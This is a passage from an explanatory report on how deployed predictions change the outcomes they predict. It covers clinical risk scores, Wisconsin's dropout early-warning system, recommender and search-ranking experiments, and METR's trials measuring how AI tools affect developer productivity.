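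|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | no one | benefit | harm |
| Patients expected to do badly | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients expected to do badly | no one | harm | benefit |

The heart drug belongs in the last row. If the hospital also has 1,000 patients with a 20% risk, who never reach the threshold, the AUC is 0.62 before anyone gets the drug. Afterwards both groups have a 20% risk, so the AUC falls to 0.5. A hospital that withdrew the score because of this drop would have 200 more heart attacks.

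In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme. They recommend the table only for checking scores that hospitals have already deployed without a proper trial. For a new score, they would randomly choose which caregivers have access to it, then compare outcomes between the patients of caregivers with and without access.

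Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, since the centre predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if each group's treatment stays the same or makes no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that a score calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because a score can stay calibrated and still help patients by sparing them an unpleasant treatment that doesn't work.

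The warning also disappears once the centre retrains the model. The new score predicts 60% and 20%, the policy stays the same, and the predictions are exactly right. The model is now performatively stable, as described earlier, but 100 more patients in every 1,000 die than before the centre introduced the score.

Training the score for the lowest error after deployment would not help either, because it rewards the steering described earlier. The squared error for the fast group is lower when patients go untreated (0.16) than when they get radiotherapy (0.24). *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pull towards extreme values in a simple model of yes-or-no outcomes that follow the predictions.

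Withholding treatment can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. If ECMO improves enough to save some of them, a hospital that follows the rule won't find out.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking at patients who got treatment despite a poor predicted outcome. But doctors probably had reasons for treating them. If those patients looked healthier than their scores indicated, their survival will make the treatment seem more effective than it is.

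### Several models in one hospital

A hospital may use many scores at once, and each can alter the data the others depend on. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They used models that predicted death and acute kidney injury in the first five days, and varied how often clinicians acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked.

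To compare models, they set each one to flag 90% of the patients who had the predicted outcome, then measured its *specificity*, the share of the other patients it correctly did not flag. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A mortality model built after a kidney model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models were in use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

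The second result probably happens because the kidney model prompts treatment that saves some patients. A mortality model trained on their records then associates the warning signs of kidney injury with a lower risk of death than they would carry without that treatment.

These losses don't measure harm, because the simulated treatments also prevented deaths and a score can lose accuracy by prompting treatment that works, as the heart drug shows. In the simulation, none of the updating strategies worked in every setting. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid called on health systems to track the people whom predictions affect. Most of the proposed remedies depend on this tracking, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

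Later evidence from working hospitals is hard to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model of death after surgery whose AUC fell modestly when researchers tested it on new patients. But the original data included outpatients and the new data covered only inpatients, so the fall may be unrelated to feedback. Many hospitals collect no such evidence. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that over 90% of the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration lack prospective surveillance.

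### Predicting from predictions

An evaluator would like to know what would have happened to the same person with a different score. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang write this as

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

Here x stands for the person's features, ŷ for the prediction and Y for the outcome, and "do" means somebody imposes the prediction, as in an experiment. An evaluator who knew M could put any new model's predictions into it and work out the average outcome before deploying that model.

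Past data are usually not enough to determine M, because a deployed model is a fixed function of the features. Suppose the outcome is 3x + 0.5ŷ, and the deployed model always predicts ŷ = 2x. The recorded outcome is then always 4x. Two other formulas also fit these data perfectly: 4x, in which the prediction has no effect, and 2ŷ, in which the outcome depends only on the prediction. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these formulas from the true one, so M is not structurally identifiable.

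Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observed this failure in a simulation based on US census data. They trained a model on 200,000 records that included the old predictions, and it attributed the whole outcome to those predictions. When a new predictor replaced the old one, the model did worse than one trained without the predictions. Recording predictions is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The paper proves that any one of three further conditions makes M identifiable.

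The simplest is randomness. If the system adds noise to its scores, people with the same features get different scores, and the differences in their outcomes show the effect. This works only for scores that the noise could have produced. In the heart drug example, the hospital could ignore the score for 100 randomly chosen patients. It would expect 40 heart attacks among them and 180 among the other 900, a difference of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10. The drug could have prevented 20 of the 40 heart attacks in the first group.

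M is also identifiable if the score is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome. For example, if the direct effect is a straight line and the score contains a squared term, any squared pattern in the outcomes must have come through the score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think this is often reasonable, since modern models are very complex. But an evaluator has to assume that the direct effect is simple, and cannot confirm this from data collected under one fixed score.

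The last condition is that the prediction takes only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". The label changes abruptly at a cutoff while people's features vary smoothly across it, so a jump in outcomes there is evidence of the label's effect. To apply the estimate to everyone, the evaluator must assume that the label and the features affect the outcome separately, so that the label has the same effect on each person. Without that assumption, the estimate holds only for people near the cutoff.

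All three results assume that the score does not change people's features and that one person's score does not affect anyone else's outcome. Even when the conditions hold, the paper advises using the estimates for small updates to a model, because errors grow as the new predictions move away from the old ones.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

A threshold design, which statisticians call *regression discontinuity*, can estimate a drug's effect without randomisation. If the cutoff for treatment is a risk score of 30%, a patient at 31% gets the drug and a patient at 29% does not, although the two are nearly alike. If outcomes change sharply at 30%, the drug is the likely cause.

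*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. If that attention helps, a high-risk label should be self-defeating, because it makes the pupil more likely to graduate on time.

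The system assigned labels using a cutoff of 0.785. It added a margin of about 0.03 to each score to get an upper figure and subtracted the margin to get a lower one. Pupils were labelled high risk if their upper figure was below the cutoff and low risk if their lower figure was above it, so pupils with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 would usually have got different labels. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues took pupils whose upper or lower figure was within 0.01 of the cutoff, fitted a straight line on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. They included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The table also shows the results for the high-risk label when they halved or doubled the 0.01 window.

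| Change of label | Window | Pupils | Change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 points | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to +7.3 |

The estimates are all positive, but each is compatible with no effect. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe the results as largely insensitive to the window, although doubling it halved the estimate for the high-risk label. A much more precise answer would be hard to get, because halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many pupils near the cutoff, and the study already used four year groups with about 215,000 pupils in total.

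Two checks supported the design. Pupils on either side of the cutoff had similar attendance and backgrounds, and scores did not bunch on one side, as they might if someone had adjusted them to get a particular label.

The system also ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. But the scores were too pessimistic. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. The label's effect at the cutoff is unlikely to be more than about 12 points, so most of this 45-point difference is probably ordinary miscalibration rather than a result of the schools' help.

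As a second check, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues tried predicting from predictions. They trained one model on the pupils' features and another on the features plus the system's scores and labels. The AUCs were 0.862 and 0.863, so adding the scores and labels barely improved prediction. This is weak evidence that the scores had no effect, because the test only works if pupils with the same features have different scores. Such differences came only from the system's yearly retraining, which may have changed the scores too little.

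### What the Wisconsin estimate leaves out

The estimate is of the label's effect, because nobody systematically recorded the help that pupils received. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores. If only one in five labelled pupils got extra help because of the label, a 5-point average effect would mean a 25-point effect for those who got it. An average effect of zero could mean that the help didn't work or that pupils never got it.

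The estimate also applies only to pupils near the cutoff, who were much more likely to graduate than many others with the high-risk label. If a school has a fixed number of counselling hours, the pupil just inside the high-risk group may get hours that the pupil just outside it would otherwise have had. A 5-point gap could then be a 2.5-point gain for one and a 2.5-point loss for the other, with no overall benefit.

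Randomising whole schools avoids some of these problems. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues cite a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

The value of a score also depends on what would replace it. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues built a simpler model that used only information about a pupil's school and district. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the equivalent group from a model that also used individual data. They argue that help which raises the graduation rate by 5 percentage points would do about as much good in either group. If so, individual scores could have a real effect compared with no scores, but almost none compared with sending the help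 to struggling schools.

### When the score or the threshold changes

Hospitals often update their scores and thresholds. Earlier patients' outcomes then affect later patients' scores, which violates an assumption of the ordinary threshold design. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues solve this by calculating the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold. They then compare patients who are similar across all these scores but received different care.

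In one simulation, a heart disease prevention programme had room for 30% of patients. The risk threshold for referral started at 10% and was adjusted after every 100 patients until it settled at around 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised the chance of attending a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (interval 19.3 to 28.8). The true effect in the simulation was 24.7 points. To use this method, a hospital would have to keep every old version of its model and the data needed to rerun it.

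### How this differs from fitting an epidemic

The deaths in Santiago were not enough to tell how much behaviour had mattered, because they did not show how much risky contact had fallen. A hospital can record each patient's score, treatment and outcome, so an evaluator can see how doctors responded to the scores instead of inferring it from outcomes. The evaluator can also compare thousands of patients in the same month, whereas an epidemic produces one curve in each place. If a trial or a score threshold creates some variation in who gets treatment, the evaluator can estimate the treatment's effect directly, without a theory of why doctors act on scores.

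This advantage depends on the response being specific to one person and on outcomes not spreading between people. A threshold design compares people within a system that is already running, so any effect the system has on both sides of the threshold cancels out. If Wisconsin's scores made counsellors more attentive to every pupil, or led them to stop relying on their own judgement, graduation rates would change on both sides of 0.785, and the gap between them would not reveal the change. A single comparison also would not reveal steerability, which can build up over months of use.

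## Recommendations and search rankings that steer users

Wisconsin's system scored each pupil once a year, but a video platform makes new recommendations to the same person every day. The recommendations shape what the person watches, and the platform trains its recommender on that viewing. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two users, one who likes drama and horror films and one who likes drama and science fiction. A new platform recommends a drama to both, and both rate it highly. The platform then recommends more dramas, gets more high ratings, and treats the two users as if they had the same taste. Its predictions are accurate, but it gets no data showing that one user also likes horror and the other science fiction.

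An evaluator of such a platform wants to know its *steerability*, or how much the platform's action changes what a user later consumes. The feedback loop can cause errors even when no user's taste changes.

### Ratings that stay wrong with unlimited data

Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, model a platform that scores items by their ratings. An item's value to a user is

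V = Q + θ + ε,

where Q is the item's quality, θ is the user's personal liking for it, and ε is random noise. The user knows θ but the platform does not. The platform gives each item a score s. The user picks the item with the highest s + θ and then reports V as a rating. If every score equalled Q, everyone would pick the item that suited them best. The obvious way to estimate Q is to average the ratings.

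Suppose a platform offers two films, one worth 3.2 stars and the other 3.0. A fifth of users have a special liking for the better film, which adds a star to their rating. Independently, a fifth have a special liking for the worse film, with the same effect. If the platform starts with the correct scores, most people pick the better film, whether or not they have a special liking for it, and their ratings average 3.44. The only people who pick the worse film are those with a special liking for it and not for the other, so its ratings average 4.0. Its score soon overtakes the better film's. People with no special liking for either film then start to pick it, and its average falls. In the long run both averages settle at about 3.49, and the worse film has the higher score 28% of the time. About 19% of users pick the film they would like less, however many ratings the platform collects.

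Schmit and Riquelme proved this for K items when each user has a special liking for each item with probability p. Scores that approach the average rating go on misleading users for ever if the gap in quality between the two best items is smaller than

(1 − p)^K / ((1 − p)^K + p).

If a special liking is worth 1, the limit is 0.86 with 100 items and a p of 1/50. The result also holds for standard algorithms that try out items they have little data on, because the problem is who chooses each item, not how many people do. The biases could cancel out for some other patterns of taste, but they did not in simulations with several patterns.

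One remedy is to assign items at random, but a travel site can't send people to random hotels. Another is to ask users how the item compared with their expectations. A user expected s + θ, so the answer is roughly V − s − θ, and adding s back leaves the quality plus noise. Asking users to compare does not work for platforms that learn from clicks or viewing time. Krauth and colleagues instead weight each rating according to how likely the platform was to recommend that item, given the data it had at the time. The weighting improved recommendations in simulations, but outside evaluators rarely have access to those probabilities.

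### The platform as a controller

Schmit and Riquelme's users each arrive once, so their model cannot show how recommendations change a person's viewing from week to week. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, treat the platform as a controller, like a thermostat that measures the temperature, adjusts the heating and measures again. Let u be what a user watches in a week and *a* what the platform recommends. (Cheng and colleagues use x and u for these.) Their model is

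```
u(t) = f(u(t−1)) + g(a(t−1)) + ξ(t)
a(t) = h(u(t)) + r(a(t−1))
```

The function f represents habit and g the effect of recommendations. The term ξ (xi) stands for outside events, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that leads people to watch videos about cryptocurrency. The platform's response to viewing is represented by h, and r determines how far it sticks to its earlier recommendations. The two equations form a coupled model.

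Steerability is the change in average viewing when somebody replaces the recommendation *a* with another, a′:

S(a, a′) = E[u(t) | do(a(t−1) = a′)] − E[u(t) | do(a(t−1) = a)].

It depends only on g. As with logged risk scores, a fixed rule makes this effect hard to separate from others, in this case the effect of habit. But Cheng and colleagues use the fact that a platform deals with the same people repeatedly.

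### The same viewing with and without steering

Suppose the share of a user's viewing that goes to sport is

u = (1 − k)b + ka,

where b is the user's own preference, *a* is the share of sport in the recommendations and k is steerability. Each week the platform sets *a* to last week's u plus 0.1.

Viewing eventually settles at u = 0.4, with *a* at 0.5. This could mean that k is 0 and b is 0.4, so the recommendations have no effect. It could also mean that k is 0.5 and b is 0.3, in which case sport takes up ten percentage points more of the user's viewing than it would if the recommendations matched the user's own preference. Any k from 0 to 0.8 fits equally well with a suitable b, and years of settled data would not narrow the range.

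Now suppose a big match raises viewing to 0.5 for one week. The table shows the share of sport that the platform recommends and the share that the user watches.

| Week | No steering (k = 0, b = 0.4): recommended | Watched | Steering (k = 0.5, b = 0.3): recommended | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Week of the match | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One week later | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
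| Two weeks later | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.425 |

The match raises the next week's recommendations by 0.1 in both cases, for a reason unrelated to the platform, so it works like an experiment that raises them at random. If viewing that week is 0.05 above its usual level, k is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

The calculation assumes that the match affects viewing directly for only one week and leaves b unchanged. If k is 0 but half of the extra interest lasts into the following week, viewing will also be 0.45. The same happens if k is 0 and watching more sport has raised the user's own preference to 0.45. A single shock can't distinguish these explanations from steering.

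### Why the general model needs two shocks

Cheng and colleagues allow for habit, so they need more variation than one match provides. Suppose two users both watched 50% sport last week, and the platform had been recommending 40% sport to one and 60% to the other. If it now recommends the average of last week's viewing and its earlier recommendation, they get 45% and 55%. Habit affects both equally, because they watched the same amount. If the user who gets 55% watches five points more sport than the other, recommendations are the likely cause, and k is again 0.5.

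Such pairs exist only if one outside shock has made the users' earlier recommendations differ and a later one has made their viewing the same. Cheng and colleagues proved that shocks in the two preceding periods are enough to identify steerability. With shocks in fewer periods, there is always some starting situation in which the data do not determine it. If f, g, h and r are all linear, one shock can be enough, provided the evaluator has records of at least two periods before the outcome.

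The platform must also be *responsive*, meaning roughly that shocks to viewing affect its later recommendations in enough different ways. In the general model, the platform in the sport example fails this condition because its recommendations depend only on last week's viewing. It would give both users the same recommendations, so steering could not be separated from habit, however many shocks there were. The example worked only because it assumed there was no habit.

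The proof also assumes that the shocks are independent of one another, that only the previous period matters, and that the effects of habit and recommendations are additive. A month-long tournament violates the first assumption. The user who got more sport recommendations because of an earlier match is probably still following the tournament, so the comparison attributes some of the tournament's effect to the platform. Preferences that shift gradually over months cause a similar error, because two users who watched the same amount last week may have different tastes.

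The method is practical because it assumes that only the previous period matters. An evaluator who adjusts for a long history needs users with the same history but different recommendations, and the longer the history, the fewer such users there are. Cheng and colleagues showed this with US avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action and purchases as consumption. When they adjusted for one earlier period, they could make every comparison, and purchases were about 15% lower at high prices. When they adjusted for nine, half of the purchase histories had no high-price case to compare.

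They conclude that the one-period assumption also describes reality well, but their check for bias does little to support this. It resamples the data with the same length of history each time, so it can detect missing comparisons but not the influence of older events that the analysis left out. The method seems promising for outside auditors, who usually can't randomise a platform's recommendations, but avocado prices are a weak test of it.

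### Surges of visitors at Amazon

Researchers used outside shocks to study recommendations before this theory existed. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) asked how many of the visits that came through Amazon's recommendations would have happened without them. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations, but someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

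They used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014, covering 2.1 million people and 1.38 million products. They looked for days when visits to a product jumped to at least five times their usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. Steady direct visits suggest that demand for the recommended products had not changed, so the recommendations probably caused any extra clicks on them. They required steady direct visits because an event such as an author's television appearance can raise interest in all of the author's books at once.

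Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 visitors click on a recommendation. On the day of a surge it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits brought 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. If the recommendations cause clicks at the same rate on a normal day, they account for only 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 visitors would have found the recommended product some other way.

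Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 such surges, about 90% of which met their condition for steady demand. The rate was about 3%, and they estimated that the recommendations caused at most a quarter of the clicks on them. This result applies to people who arrive in a surge. They may be less interested in related products than ordinary visitors are, in which case the true share is higher. But the paper cites a randomised trial on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by only 5% to 9%. A quarter of 30% is 7.5%, which is in that range, although the shops and kinds of recommendation differed.

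### Changing the order of search results

A browser extension lets outsiders experiment on a platform without its cooperation. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built one called Powermeter, which rearranged Google and Bing search results before the user saw them. It chose an arrangement at random for each new search and reused it if the user repeated the search. This added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice.

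Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers discarded each person's first four days and any pages the extension could not read reliably. Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place but 24% when it swapped places with the second result, a loss of about 44%. When it swapped places with the third result, its share fell by 27 percentage points. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place.

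The European Commission's case against Google, which led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017, motivated the study. The Commission alleged that Google had moved rival shopping services down the page while displaying its own in prominent boxes. For searches where Google showed such a box, the combination of ads, boxes and a one-place drop reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

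In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that all the rankings were therefore close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would tend to keep whichever order it started with. Google's order still contained some information about relevance, because its top result got more clicks in first place than either of the other two results did when placed first.

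These estimates do not require a model of why people click on the top result, but they assume that rearranging the results of one search does not affect behaviour in later searches. That is plausible for small swaps. The Commission's experiment on Bing made larger changes and had to stop after a week because the quality of the results suffered. The extension's users were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The extension also recorded data only when someone clicked, so it missed searches that users abandoned because of the new order.

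Searches without clicks matter more now that search engines answer questions themselves. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, used another browser extension to hide Google's AI-written summaries from a randomly chosen group. According to the researchers' account in ProMarket, the experiment ran for two weeks in early 2026 with more than 1,000 participants, and the summaries cut clicks on unpaid links to other sites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. A search engine that learns from clicks will learn less from those searches, and a missing click may mean either that the summary answered the question or that nothing on the page was useful.

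### Clicks now and preferences later

Experiments with search results measure what people click on when they see a particular page. Finding out whether a platform changes what people want takes longer. The largest recent experiment found little sign of such a change. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, two million randomly chosen users got random posts instead of a personalised feed, while six million others kept the usual algorithm.

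Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which in this study meant abusive political posts aimed mainly at Muslims. They also spent 35% less time on the platform. They shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, and were 18% more likely to share a toxic post that they saw. Kalra concludes that users seek out posts that match their existing tastes. Surveys found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

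Kalra estimates that a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. The random feed gave all its users roughly the same mix of posts, which left too little variation to estimate the influence of exposure from the experiment alone, so Kalra relied on a model in which users' tastes are fixed and match what the algorithm showed them before the experiment. The model therefore assumes how much of a user's viewing came from taste, which data from a settled period could not reveal in the sport example. The survey result is more direct evidence. But the most affected users moved to other apps, where they may have seen similar posts, so their attitudes might have stayed the same even if exposure matters.

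The users had also spent time with the algorithm before Kalra switched it off. Suppose a year of recommendations has raised a user's own preference for some topic from 0.3 to 0.4. If an experimenter then removes the recommendations for a month, the preference may well stay at 0.4. The experimenter would then find no effect on preferences, even though the recommendations had already changed them.

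Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided this problem by studying switches in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of changing feeds compared with staying on the same one.

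| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off is statistically significant at the 5% level. A small sample does not explain this, because three times as many people started with the algorithm as without it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users started following those activists, whose posts would then appear in the chronological feed too. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, seven weeks of the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in their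 chronological feed by nine percentage points. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes.

The study is good evidence that switching an algorithm on can change attitudes within weeks, but weaker evidence that the change lasts. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing people who had chosen different feeds before the study. They adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but the two groups may also have differed in personality. And if attitudes persist because people still see posts from the accounts they followed, the lasting change is partly in their list of accounts rather than their preferences, and unfollowing those accounts might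 reverse some of it.

Theory suggests that lasting effects depend on how the platform learns. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a model in which users' preferences drift towards what they see while the algorithm treats those preferences as fixed. In the model, algorithms that mostly repeat what has worked so far can push preferences to extremes. This result shows what could happen if preferences drift in this way, but the drift itself is an assumption.

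A trial could test for lasting change more directly by giving new users a personalised feed for randomly chosen lengths of time, then giving all of them the same feed and measuring their choices for several months. Differences in clicks that persisted under the shared feed would be evidence of lasting change, while any that disappeared immediately would be short-run steering. The researchers would also have to reset the accounts that users follow, to separate changed preferences from changed feeds. The platform would need to keep the groups' data apart, since shared training data can contaminate the comparison.

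## AI assistants whose users change how they work

AI assistants can change how people work, including which tasks they take on. After a while, some people no longer want to work without them, which makes it hard for evaluators to find a comparison group. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how AI affects programmers' speed.

### METR's trial of early 2025

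Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial estimated

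S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a positive S means that AI slowed people down. The estimate was +19%. (The raw difference was 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder, and the analysis used the developers' forecasts to adjust for this.) The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

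The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so the 19% figure is out of date. The trial's design is still useful because they listed their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Other outcome measures are easier to distort. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so an evaluator who counted lines would have found a large gain in the same trial.

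### How the comparison group shrank

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the data. The table shows the estimates METR (2026) published for each group.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
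|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread, and the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) calls the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. Both later intervals include zero.

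The main problem was that a growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, though METR thinks this affected a minority of tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

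Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to an hour each, so it reduces the total by 30%, from 40 hours to 28. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, a trial of the remaining seven will show a reduction of 11%, from 28 hours to 25. If everyone whom AI helps declines to take part, the trial will show no effect.

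METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI helped. This conclusion depends on developers knowing where AI helps them, and in the first trial they were wrong about its average effect. Some may also avoid working without AI because they find it tedious, even when it is no slower. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides a partial check on whether developers know where AI helps. AI reduced the time by about 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save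 at least an hour, and by about 5% on the rest. This suggests that they can partly predict where it helps, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a bigger difference, and did not report the uncertainty.

TFD also made a rough correction for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that benefited most in the sample, the overall reduction in time would be about 20%. But a task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it has a reduction of 90%, far larger than any TFD estimated from the remaining data. The data METR kept cannot determine how large the correction should be.

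### Estimates without an AI-free group

METR has since tried several methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. Most of them face a new difficulty, which is that people with AI choose different tasks. METR (2026) illustrates this with a developer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making changes to code, which take five hours each. AI then cuts a code change to one hour. If the developer keeps dividing the day equally, output goes from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. There are three ways to calculate the gain:

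- The old day's work took 8 hours and now takes 4.8, a gain of 1.67 times.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would once have taken 24, a gain of 3 times.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, value has risen 2.24 times.

METR shows that the gain in value lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new tasks if people divide their time optimally and know how much AI helps with each task. The gain on old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The gain on new tasks overstates the benefit, because nobody would have spent 24 hours on those tasks without AI. In this example, the feedback effect is the rise from 1.67 to 2.24, which occurs only because the developer changed what to work on.

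Transcripts of people working with AI record the tasks they do with it, not the tasks they would have done without it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff, using a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the real gain. When one person reviewed eight of their own code changes, work they would not have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The staff member with the largest savings also ran the most agents at once, which suggests that a trial of one task at a time may miss part of the benefit.

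A survey of 349 technical workers found a similar gap between speed and value (METR, 2026). The median reported gain was 3 times in speed but 1.4 to 2 times in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. These answers depend on how well people can imagine their work without AI, and the developers in that trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

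An evaluator can also compare a company's current output with its past output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from a report that staff at the AI company Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful because developers in the 2025 trial wrote more lines with AI but took longer over their tasks.

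METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A comparison over time doesn't need a group working without AI, but separating the effect of AI from that of other changes requires a judgement like METR's 80% attribution.

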